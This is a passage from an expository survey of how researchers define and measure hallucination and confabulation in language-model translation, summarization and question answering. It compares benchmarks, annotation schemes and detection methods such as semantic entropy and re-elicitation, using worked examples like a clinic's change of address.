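Suppose the aligner pairs the Dutch "het" ("the") with "its", "raketprogramma" with "missile program", and the words around them with their obvious counterparts. It leaves "van" and "Noord-Korea" unpaired. The next word, "vormt", pairs with "represents", which ends the run of unpaired words at two. That is enough for a flag when *n* is 2 but not when *n* is 3, unless the software splits "Noord-Korea" at the hyphen.

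If the aligner instead pairs "Noord-Korea" with "its", only "van" is left over, and the translation passes at either setting. This pairing is defensible, because the name fills the role that the pronoun had in English. The result therefore depends on whether "North Korea's" is a translation of "its", which is the point in dispute.

On real translations, the test found most of the small additions but raised many false alarms. Vasileva and Sim ran it with *n* = 2 on 197 English-to-Italian translations, 22 of which translators had marked as containing overgeneration. The test flagged 17 of the 22, but also 59 translations that the translators had not marked. The five it missed had one-word additions; for example, one Italian sentence has a "breathtaking" view of the sea where the English has only a view. Vasileva and Sim's quality-estimation software, retrained to penalize overgeneration, raised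 no false alarms on the same data but found only four of the 22.

Many of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages. In one, the Italian translation of "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" used "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal") for "get", and the aligner failed to connect all three words with the English one. In another, "keeping our fingers crossed" became "we keep our fingers crossed and hope". Vasileva and Sim found it hard to say whether "and hope" should count as an addition. The extra words state a hope that the idiom already implies.

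### Wrong languages, refusals and omissions

A language model translates by following an instruction, which it can also fail to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore define a hallucination as any departure from the constraints of the instruction or the source. Their dataset, HalloMTBench, covers translation from English into 11 languages and divides hallucinations into two classes. Untranslated text and output in the wrong language count as detachment from the instruction, while added content and repeated words count as detachment from the source.

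To build the dataset, Wu and colleagues had four commercial models produce about 16 million translations. An output became a candidate if at least two of three other models judged it a hallucination. Five professional linguists then checked and classified the candidates, leaving 5,435 examples. A typical addition is a Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" in which the speaker buys the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The category leaves out what they call "minor over-translations". The judges looked only for added factual information, so they would probably have accepted the "breathtaking" view and flagged "North Korea's".

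*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) likewise counts any failure to follow the translation instruction as a hallucination. But if somebody asks for Japanese and gets an accurate Chinese translation, the result may be useless to them, yet the model has not invented anything. By the criterion of detachment from the source, this is an ordinary error. Dale and colleagues had their annotators discard such outputs along with garbled ones, arguing that a reader can see what is wrong without looking at the source, whereas a fluent hallucination misleads. The example of wrong-language output in HalloMTBench is not clearly in the wrong language. It is a Chinese phrase for "small arms" followed by two dates, and the same characters are the standard Japanese term.

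The choice has a large effect on the numbers. In HalloMTBench, wrong-language output made up 69.2% of the hallucinations from GPT-4o mini, while additions made up 68.8% of those from Qwen3-Max. A count of fabrications alone would exclude most of GPT-4o mini's examples but keep most of Qwen3-Max's.

When a model responds to a sentence containing profanity by apologizing and declining to translate, the apology translates none of the source, so Vasileva and Sim class it as detached. They class introductory phrases such as "Translation into Italian:" as partially detached. "Detached" is an accurate label for the apology, but hardly anybody would mistake an apology for what the author wrote. If fabrication means invented content, it should cover only text that a reader could take for part of the translation.

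HalloMTBench has no category for omissions, which is right on this view of fabrication, because leaving out a word invents nothing. Other researchers record omissions separately, as HalOmi does. *M²PO* (2025) treats hallucination and omission as two distinct ways of being unfaithful to the source. *Critical error categories and examples*, a set of guidelines for annotators, distinguishes mistranslations, hallucinations and deletions, and allows all three to be critical. Omissions can still do harm. In an example from Unbabel, the Spanish translation of "We did not process a refund" dropped the "not" and told the customer that the company had processed one. Unbabel lists this with its hallucinations, but every Spanish word translates something in the English, so by the criterion of detachment it is an ordinary error, like the missing "not" in a transcript.

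The largest dataset of this kind is *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026). Professional translators marked spans in 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per pair. The paper's abstract describes hallucinations as outputs that may be fluent "yet unfaithful to the source content". That phrase alone doesn't separate hallucination from mistranslation, because a translation that gives the wrong month is also unfaithful. HAT is more than a hundred times the size of HalOmi, but their hallucination rates are comparable only if HAT's translators applied something like the three questions.

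### Words that human translators add

The most serious objection to treating unsupported text as fabrication is that human translators add words on purpose. They call the practice explicitation, which means stating outright what the source leaves implicit. A translator may explain who a politician is, or convert miles into kilometers, for readers who would otherwise not understand. *PragExTra* (2025) collects 2,700 sentence pairs from TED talks and the European Parliament to study such additions. Its first step is to look for words with no partner in the source, which is also how Vasileva and Sim look for confabulations. Finding an addition through alignment therefore doesn't show whether it is appropriate.

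Language models do this too. Among translations from newer models, Vasileva and Sim's test flagged an Italian one that expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales", and another that turned "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, into the usual Italian term for "emergency room". They also praise a translation in which "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner". Such cases may still make up only a small share of false alarms. Of the 59 in the Italian test, whose translations dated from 2023, only three were strictly explicitation.

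Defenders of the criterion can reply that an addition should be judged by what it does for the reader. Examiners of human translators already do something similar. The American Translators Association's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2017), which it used for its certification exam, lists "addition" under errors that make the translation less clear or less useful. An expansion that helps the reader would not fit that description. This test can be applied without knowing what a model intended.

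The reply works well for "New South Wales", which tells an Italian reader what the abbreviation means and adds nothing to the author's meaning. It works less well for "North Korea". Naming the country serves a clear purpose, but the addition is false if the author meant Iran. A legitimate explicitation must therefore meet a second condition, that the source or its context already implies the added content. "Al's shop" meets this condition only if Al's was a shop rather than, say, a bar or an apartment, and the sentence alone does not show which it was.

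Whether an addition is acceptable also depends on the translation's purpose. Vasileva and Sim concede that a model which expands an abbreviation has not considered the genre, the client's instructions or the audience as a human translator would. An Italian reader of a news story may need "DOJ" expanded to "Department of Justice", while a specialist may not. A hotel might be happy for its translator to add that the sea view is breathtaking, but a buyer who ordered a translation of a surveyor's report could fairly complain about the same addition, because the surveyor didn't write it.

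## Summarization: content the document does not support

A summary, unlike a translation, has to leave out most of its source, so researchers who check summaries for invented content look only for statements that the document does not support. On the strictest version of this standard, even a true statement counts against the summary if the document does not support it. *AgenticSum* (2026), a study of summaries of clinical notes, applies this version. The language model that marks hallucinations has to treat the note as the sole ground truth, without using clinical knowledge or plausible inference.

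The rule appeals to people who must rely on the summary instead of the document. Suppose a doctor reads a summary of a colleague's note that adds that the patient has diabetes. Even if the patient does have diabetes, the doctor will wrongly believe that the colleague recorded it, and may assume that the colleague took it into account when choosing a drug. The rule also helps when the document is wrong. Someone who reads a summary of a witness statement wants to know what the witness claimed, including the false parts.

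### True and false additions in news summaries

The division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from summarization research. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had a one-sentence summary by a journalist and one summary from each of four systems. PtGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, and TConvS2S was a convolutional network. TranS2S and BertS2S were Transformers, the design behind today's language models, but only BertS2S started from a model already trained on a large body of other text.

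Three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words that the article did not support. They labeled a span intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article and extrinsic if it added something new. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The TranS2S model produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan had not been mayor, but the span is intrinsic because the article mentions both him and the mayoralty. The PtGen model produced "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the article mentions no Nigel.

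The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each source. A summary counts as hallucinated only if it contains at least one word that all three annotators marked.

| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic, but judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
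| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not assessed |

The journalists made extrinsic additions more often than any of the machines. Each journalist's "summary" was the article's opening sentence, which the dataset separates from the rest of the text. A fact that the journalist gave only in that sentence, such as the year of the London election, therefore has no support in the remaining text.

For the last column, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check the machine summaries that contained hallucinations. Across the four systems, they unanimously judged only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations to be true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. But the annotators judged whole summaries, so a true addition counted as erroneous if the same summary contained another mistake. For example, a fifth system, which the researchers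 left out of the human evaluation, correctly added "2016" to the election story but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". The share of individual additions that were true may therefore have been higher than 6%. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much hallucinated content was true and could provide useful background.

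Maynez and colleagues define hallucination by the document alone, but they accept hallucinations that are true and improve the summary. Their 73.1% figure for BertS2S therefore measures how often it departed from the article, including any departures they would accept.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Most authors call both intrinsic and extrinsic content hallucination. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), for example, lists ten types of hallucination in summaries of financial texts, including swapped names and flipped negations as well as fabricated details. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, reserve the word for extrinsic additions and treat intrinsic cases as misrepresentations of the source. The annotator instructions in *BLooP* (2026) similarly list "conflict" and "hallucination" as separate ways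 a summary can be inconsistent.

Suppose a clinic's notice reads: "The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March. Dr. Amin, the director, expects to see 200 patients a week there. The pharmacy is staying on Mill Lane." A program's five-sentence summary adds that the clinic's lease had run out, which is true, and that the new building has a café, which is false.

| Summary sentence | Maynez and colleagues | Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues |
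|---|---|---|
| The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March. | Supported | Supported |
| The pharmacy moved to Harlow Street. | Intrinsic hallucination | Misrepresentation |
| Dr. Amin sees 200 patients a week. | Intrinsic hallucination | Misrepresentation |
| The clinic's lease had run out. | Extrinsic hallucination | Hallucination (true) |
| The new building has a café. | Extrinsic hallucination | Hallucination (false) |
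| **Hallucinations** | **4 of 5** | **2 of 5** |

The choice of definition can also change which program looks better. If a second program wrote two supported sentences and three additions, it would have three hallucinations under either definition. It would beat the first program on the broad definition and lose to it on the narrow one. In the 2020 figures, the journalists rank third of the five sources when both kinds count, but last when only extrinsic additions do.

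The narrow definition better matches the contrast between error and fabrication, since a reader can trace "The pharmacy moved to Harlow Street" to words in the notice that the program mixed up. But it can also classify a contradiction, such as the claim that the clinic has closed for good, as fabrication. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues define extrinsic errors as introducing terms or concepts that are not in the source, and the notice doesn't mention a closure.

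In their study, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 XL, a smaller open model, summarized 50 news articles, 50 US legislative bills and 50 medical papers. Linguists, lawyers and doctors marked the sentences that were inconsistent with the source and classified them. News summaries had the highest share of inconsistent sentences, and a larger share of their errors were additions. With the bills and papers, the models more often seemed to misunderstand the source. Counting only "hallucinations" would therefore show a larger relative gap between news and the specialist texts than counting every error.

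The researchers also recorded whether an addition was true, false or out of date, as when a model names a former president as the current one. A separate "mixed" label covered sentences that two annotators classified differently. In one such sentence, the model gave the science writer Silberman the first name "Jeffrey" and described his prize as being for the best book "in the English language". One annotator called the sentence extrinsic because the article gave no first name. The other called it intrinsic because of the phrase about English, but noted that this was not in the article either.

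### Error types that avoid the word

Researchers can also classify errors without deciding what counts as hallucination. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sort errors by which part of a statement is wrong. The examples below adapt theirs. The source article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. It adds that scientists do not expect a COVID-19 vaccine in the year of writing, although trials have begun.

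| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | Who or what took part | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | The FDA approved the vaccine. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
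| Linking | The order or cause connecting statements | Scientists ran human trials and then sequenced the virus. |
| Out of article | The content is not in the article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence makes no sense | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Pagnoni and colleagues had annotators apply these types to 2,250 machine summaries of news articles. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common in summaries of the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had also used, while entity and coreference errors were the most common in summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

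A developer can learn much more from such a classification than from a single hallucination rate, because a system that confuses pronouns needs a different repair from one that adds facts. The types have also proved useful for creating training examples for automatic evaluators. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) used a similar set to corrupt good summaries for this purpose.

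These error types do not record where the wrong content came from. The wrong date in the summary, 2014, appears in the article as the year of the outbreak. If the summary had said 2017, a year the article never mentions, the mistake would still be classed as a circumstance error. The out-of-article type therefore does not include all invented content, and it does not distinguish true additions from false ones.

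Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, keep this information by labeling each error twice, once for how the summary departs from the article's wording and once for its effect on the meaning. Fabrication, which they define as new words that cause an error, is one of four types of departure. The others are omitting necessary words, combining words wrongly and failing to rewrite a sentence for its new context. One article quoted a spokesman for Kindercare, a "nationally-acclaimed education, care and resource provider", about an employee named Schwab. The summary described Schwab as the provider, which Lux and colleagues class as a wrong combination that contradicts the article. All four types produced misleading sentences in the 800 summaries they annotated from four systems, so removing only the fabrications would leave many misleading sentences in place.

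### Inferences, background and things left unsaid

Readers would welcome some unsupported content, or fail to notice it. A summary of the clinic's notice might say that the clinic used to be on Mill Lane. The notice doesn't say so, but most readers would infer it because the notice says the pharmacy is "staying" there. They could be wrong, since the pharmacy may always have had a separate address.

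Recent guidelines differ on such inferences. Those in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow reasonable implications and generalizations if the original meaning "explicitly" supports them. An annotator could well accept the sentence about Mill Lane under these guidelines, although the condition is hard to apply because an implication is by nature not explicit. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) allows only what the document directly supports or trivially entails, and requires the evaluator to reject a sentence when in doubt, so the Mill Lane sentence should fail.

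Background knowledge is a harder case for the strict position, because some summaries need it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five language models on five datasets. They used four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and check each one. When the methods could consult only the source, human summaries on four of the datasets scored about 0.06 higher than the models' average (on a scale from 0 to 1). On the fifth, a set of research papers with summaries for the general public, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. When the methods could also search the web, the human score on that dataset rose to about the level of the other datasets.

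Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues explain that human writers had added accurate background that was not in the papers. The recovery is good evidence that the additions were mostly true. The researchers had told the models to add nothing for the other four datasets, but to define any technical terms they could not avoid when summarizing the research papers. A strict source-only check could therefore penalize a model for a definition that its instructions required.

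They call a claim a genuine hallucination only if no credible source can verify it. That definition suits a reader of popular science, who wants to understand the subject, but not the doctor with the colleague's note, who needs to know what the colleague wrote.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter about background. Annotators checked summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant for ten types of error, two of which concern additions. "Extrinsic conversation" means reporting that a speaker said something they did not say. "Extrinsic context" means adding an explanation from outside the conversation, such as a definition, a correction or a speaker's supposed motive. In one demonstration summary, someone asks for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". Both types count as hallucination, so an added definition counts even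 if it is correct. The two can mislead in different ways, though, because only the first misreports what a speaker said.

At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. But Ramnath and colleagues use the word broadly, to include reporting the turns of a conversation in the wrong order or attributing a remark to the wrong speaker, so the figure is not a rate of fabrication.

Ramnath and colleagues leave one type of error, "viewpoint distortion", outside the category. A summary has this error if it presents a speaker's claim as fact. For example, if an assistant says it is looking up a recipe and the summary reports that it began looking one up, the summary states as fact an action that cannot be confirmed from the conversation. The error occurred in 20.8% of the summaries. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in, say, a bank's record of a customer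 call.

People in conversation also imply a great deal that they don't say. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, describe an exchange in which Greg calls Betsy "honey", tells her he has to work late, and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". Neither speaker had said so or needed to, because both knew who Johnny was. The researchers cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

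"Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization" uses the term "circumstantial inference" for content that a conversation suggests but does not state. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors from GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller language model, but only 1% of those from BART, an older kind of summarizer. The paper counts them as errors, though it argues that they may be reasonable in casual conversation. Inferring that a patient has diabetes because a doctor discusses blood sugar would be more serious.

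Their other example shows why caution is sensible even when inferring family relationships. Cameron calls Peyton "honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton find this plausible, but people also call their partners "honey". *DIAL-SUMMER* has an error type for assumptions about a speaker's identity, such as gender or race, but its definition does not clearly cover family relationships. Its 192 summaries did not test this error type, because the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant".

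### How much inference "supported" allows

These cases suggest an objection to the whole approach. Whether a document supports a sentence depends on how much inference the judge allows, and inference comes in degrees. If so, neither "not supported" nor "fabrication" has a sharp boundary.

One response is to state how much inference is allowed. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) proposes a test in which the judge puts "According to" and the source's name before the sentence. The source supports the sentence if a "generic hearer" would affirm the result with a chosen level of confidence. "According to the notice, the clinic's lease had run out" clearly fails. "According to the notice, the clinic used to be on Mill Lane" might pass at a moderate level of confidence and fail at a high one.

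Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that real annotators differ in what they know. In one of their examples, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Somebody who follows golf knows that these mean the same thing, but anyone else would have to look it up. They also find the labels "benign" and "questionable" in FaithBench, an earlier benchmark, too vague to settle such cases.

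Their own definitions rely on entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Let D be the document, E knowledge of the outside world that does not contradict D, and s a sentence of the summary. ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ¬s is the denial of s.

- **Supported:** D ⊨ s.
- **Contradicting:** D ⊨ ¬s.
- **Out-dependent:** D ⊭ s, but D and E together ⊨ s.
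- **Fabricated:** D entails neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together ⊭ s.

The Masters sentence is out-dependent, because the article entails it only together with a fact about golf. Annotators had to cite a web page for each such case. A sentence counts as ambiguous if it can be read in two ways that would receive different labels.

This reply makes the disagreement much easier to manage, because two people who differ over the Masters sentence can agree that it needs outside knowledge and treat whether to allow it as a separate question. Of the 2,044 sentences that Ding and colleagues annotated, 74% were supported, 12% were fabricated, 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The disputed group is nearly as large as the fabricated one. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. The strict position also counts out-dependent sentences as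 errors, which could raise GPT-5's rate to as much as 22%.

The definitions leave part of the boundary unclear. By their wording, any true statement about the world that the document doesn't support is out-dependent, whether it explains a green jacket or has nothing to do with golf. In practice, the line between "out-dependent" and "fabricated" also depends on what an annotator can find online, so the clinic's lease would move from "fabricated" to "out-dependent" if somebody published it.

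The line between knowledge of the world and knowledge of the language is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of the language from E because nobody can read a document without it, and they count pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond their literal words, as part of that knowledge. Grice's maxim belongs to pragmatics, so an annotator might argue that Greg and Betsy's conversation conveys that Johnny is their son, which would make GPT-4's summary supported. Another could reply that the conversation would make just as much sense if Johnny were their grandson, so it does not entail that he is their son.

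## Question answering: confident answers without knowledge

When somebody asks a chatbot a question without giving it a document, they can still check the answer against the facts. If the chatbot says that a clinic moved to Harlow Street in April, the user can call the clinic and learn that it moved in March. But the call won't show whether the model misremembered the month or guessed it.

The closest thing to a source document is the model's training data, which is too large for an annotator to read and which many developers keep private. Most researchers therefore judge by the model's behavior. They look at how confident the answer sounds, whether it changes when they ask again, and whether rewording the question produces the right answer.

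### Training data as the reference

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, and a factual error as output that is wrong about the world. Suppose a user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. That answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris Games, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. A model that describes the collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, is hallucinating.

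The definition also excludes popular myths, because Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it. They separate hallucination from factual error because the remedies differ. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but declining doesn't update its knowledge.

The definition does not separate invention from bad memory. If the training text gave March as the month the clinic moved, the answer "April" is inconsistent with it and counts as a hallucination, just like the bookstore. Yet this is an ordinary error, since the training text covered the move.

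The benchmark's tests come closer to that distinction. One of them, PreciseWikiQA, has 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages, which Bang and colleagues assume most advanced models have read. Another asks about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, so any description of them must be made up. On PreciseWikiQA, GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions and got 45% of the others wrong. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of the others wrong. Llama has the lower hallucination rate, but GPT-4o answered more of all the questions correctly (53% against 32%).

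Wikipedia is an imperfect stand-in for the training data. A wrong answer may match some other web page that the model was trained on, in which case the benchmark counts it as a hallucination even though it isn't one by the definition. A model can also be trained on a page without retaining its content. If the only mention of the clinic was on an obscure page that left no usable trace in the weights, "April" is as much a guess as if the model had never been trained on that page.

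### Hesitant and confident answers

In the *HalluScoring 2026* competition, 13 teams submitted systems for detecting hallucinations in Arabic answers. One of its two datasets came from *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) and contains 827 questions with answers from 17 models. In that dataset, an unsupported claim that the model presents as fact is labeled a hallucination, while a wrong answer given with hesitation is labeled only an error (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026, *Halluscoring 2026*).

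The table applies the *HalluScore* guidelines to invented answers about the clinic.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| It moved in April. | Hallucination |
| I'm not sure, but it may have moved in April. | Error |
| I don't know. | Error |
| Many people believe it moved in April. | Hallucination |

The last row is labeled hallucination because of a specific instruction in the guidelines to count phrases such as "many people believe" that way. The guidelines give no reason, but the phrase repeats the false claim without expressing any doubt about it.

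The rule has a good practical reason: a reader who sees "it may have moved in April" is warned and can call the clinic before relying on the date. But the wording is little evidence of how the model arrived at the date, because the model could produce both the unhedged answer and the hedged one from the same guess or the same garbled memory.

An answer's wording also depends on the prompt. Alansari and Luqman told the models to answer briefly and without additional details, and the answers from OpenAI's o3 averaged just over five words, which leaves little room to express doubt. They labeled 80% of o3's answers as factual hallucinations, compared with 25% of GPT-5's. They had dropped candidate questions that two or fewer of the models got wrong and written new ones to exploit the weaknesses they had found, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

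A confident answer can count as a hallucination even when part of it is right. Allam, an Arabic language model, was asked in which year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. It answered "In 1945", and the annotators labeled this a hallucination. Qabbani did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. The model may well have recalled the right year and missed the error about the university, in which case its answer would be a poor example of fabrication.

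In HalluTruthQA, the competition's other dataset, annotators labeled an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one incorrect, fabricated or unsupported claim, even if the main answer was correct. Their guidelines include no exception for hesitation. In *HalluScore*, annotators label an answer with a correct main point as "no hallucination" and record false details separately. The answer "It moved in March, when Dr. Ellen Marsh opened the new building" would therefore get opposite labels in the two datasets if the month is right but the detail about Dr. Marsh is false.

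This matters for the results because in half the subtasks, teams trained their systems on both datasets but the organizers tested them on *HalluScore* alone. The best system on unseen questions had an AUROC of 0.94 on the mixed development data but only 0.77 on the test data. Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops to the harder questions in *HalluScore*. The change of rule may also have contributed.

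### Asking the same question ten times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked at whether a model gives the same answer each time. Models usually sample tokens at random, so the same question can get different replies. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a "confabulation" if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed.

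Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a number that is higher when the answers are more evenly spread over more groups.

If P(c) is the probability of a group c, the semantic entropy is

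SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simpler, "discrete" version, P(c) is just the share of the sampled answers that fall into the group. Suppose that five of ten answers say that the clinic moved in April, three say March and two say June. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

Ten answers that all mean April would score 0, however they were worded, while ten different months would score ln 10, or about 2.30. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten differently worded versions of "April" would also score about 2.30.

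The software gives each question a single score, so a user who got "March" would receive the same warning as one who got "April". The score also depends on how the software groups the answers. When a model was asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, one answer gave only the year, 1998, and two gave the date 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although all three answers were right.

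Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six models. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. These figures measure how well the score predicts wrong answers of every kind, including errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data. The researchers exclude such errors from confabulation, along with systematic failures of reasoning, because they think the causes are different. If a model had learned "April" from a misprint and gave that answer every time, its score would be 0 and the method would not flag the error.

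They attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge. That is plausible when a model names a different month every time, but less convincing for sotorasib, since a model that sometimes picks the right variant out of many has probably learned something about the drug.

### Asking in other words

Kim and colleagues treat an occasional right answer as evidence that the model has access to the relevant knowledge. They start from a wrong answer and ask the question again with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. The outcome determines the label:

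- If any attempt produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
- If none does, but the model declines to answer or voices doubt at least once, the label is "expressed uncertainty".
- If every attempt produces a wrong answer without any doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

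Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions with short answers from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They combined 30 paraphrases of each question with three instructions to answer briefly and five sampling settings. In a second version of the experiment, they added a fourth instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

Without that invitation to express uncertainty, 36% of the labeled cases were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With it, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed. Most of the apparent confabulations were answers to questions on which the model would express uncertainty if given the option.

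The researchers then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of these rely on estimates of uncertainty. Without the invitation, those seven detected semantic illusions and confabulations about equally well, but they corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and only 3.9% of the confabulations. With the invitation, they missed half of the few confabulations that remained, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better, but corrected only about 20% of confabulations.

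The definitions could account for some of this gap. A confabulation is by definition an error that rephrasing cannot fix, so a method that works by rephrasing should be expected to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears with methods that do no rephrasing. The results for outside knowledge best support this reply, because the definition of a confabulation does not rule out fixing it by looking up the answer. Methods that used outside knowledge still corrected fewer confabulations than semantic illusions, possibly because facts a model never learned tend to be obscure and therefore harder to find.

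Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on hallucination in text, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as unfaithfulness to a source and 4% as inconsistency within a response. When they surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

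The audit's categories are rather coarse. It lists *HalluLens* among the papers that count any factual error as a hallucination, although Bang and colleagues explicitly say that a factually wrong answer need not be one. No category covers a definition based on training data.

### Conflicting uses of "confabulation"

The re-elicitation test nearly reverses the 2024 meaning of "confabulation", even though Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. In the table, the right answer is March, and the model first answers "April" without hedging. The left column gives what the training text contained and what happens when someone repeats the question.

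| Training text and further replies | Bang and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It said March, and some replies are "March" | Hallucination | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| It said April by mistake, and every reply is "April" | Not a hallucination | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| It never mentioned the clinic, and the wrong month keeps changing | Hallucination | Confabulation | Confabulation |
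| It never mentioned the clinic, and the model says "I don't know" when invited | Hallucination | Confabulation, if the months vary | Expressed uncertainty |

All three definitions count a wrong month as fabrication when the model's answer keeps changing. They disagree about learned mistakes. A model that repeats a misprint from its training data has invented nothing, and its answer counts as a confabulation only under the re-elicitation test. That test detects whether the right answer is accessible, but it cannot distinguish a model that learned nothing from one that learned something false.

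*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still uses "confabulation" in its older sense, for answers that are arbitrary or contradict one another across repeated samples.

Other researchers define confabulation by the content of the answer. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, applies the word to answers outside the range of plausible responses, such as ones that invent an institution or a mechanism. By this definition, calling Sydney the capital of Australia is a factual error "within frame" rather than a confabulation, because Sydney is the right sort of answer. Marín looks for confabulations by converting questions and answers into vectors, and argues that this approach cannot separate "Sydney" from "Canberra" because the two words are used in such similar ways. *ReFACT* (2025) describes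 confabulation as plausible text with subtle factual inaccuracies, which fits the Sydney error much better than an invented institution.

Under Marín's definition, "April" is a factual error in the clinic example whether or not the model had ever read about the move. The definition is easier to apply than a test of knowledge, because a reader can see that April is a month. But it also counts a pure guess as an ordinary error if the guess is sensible.

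### Lucky guesses and borrowed doubts

The re-elicitation test also has a weakness, because a single correct guess is enough to reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the clinic and picks a month at random each time. The chance that it never says "March", the right answer, in 30 independent attempts is (11/12)³⁰, or about 7%. In the other 93% of cases, the test would wrongly classify the model as having had access to the answer.

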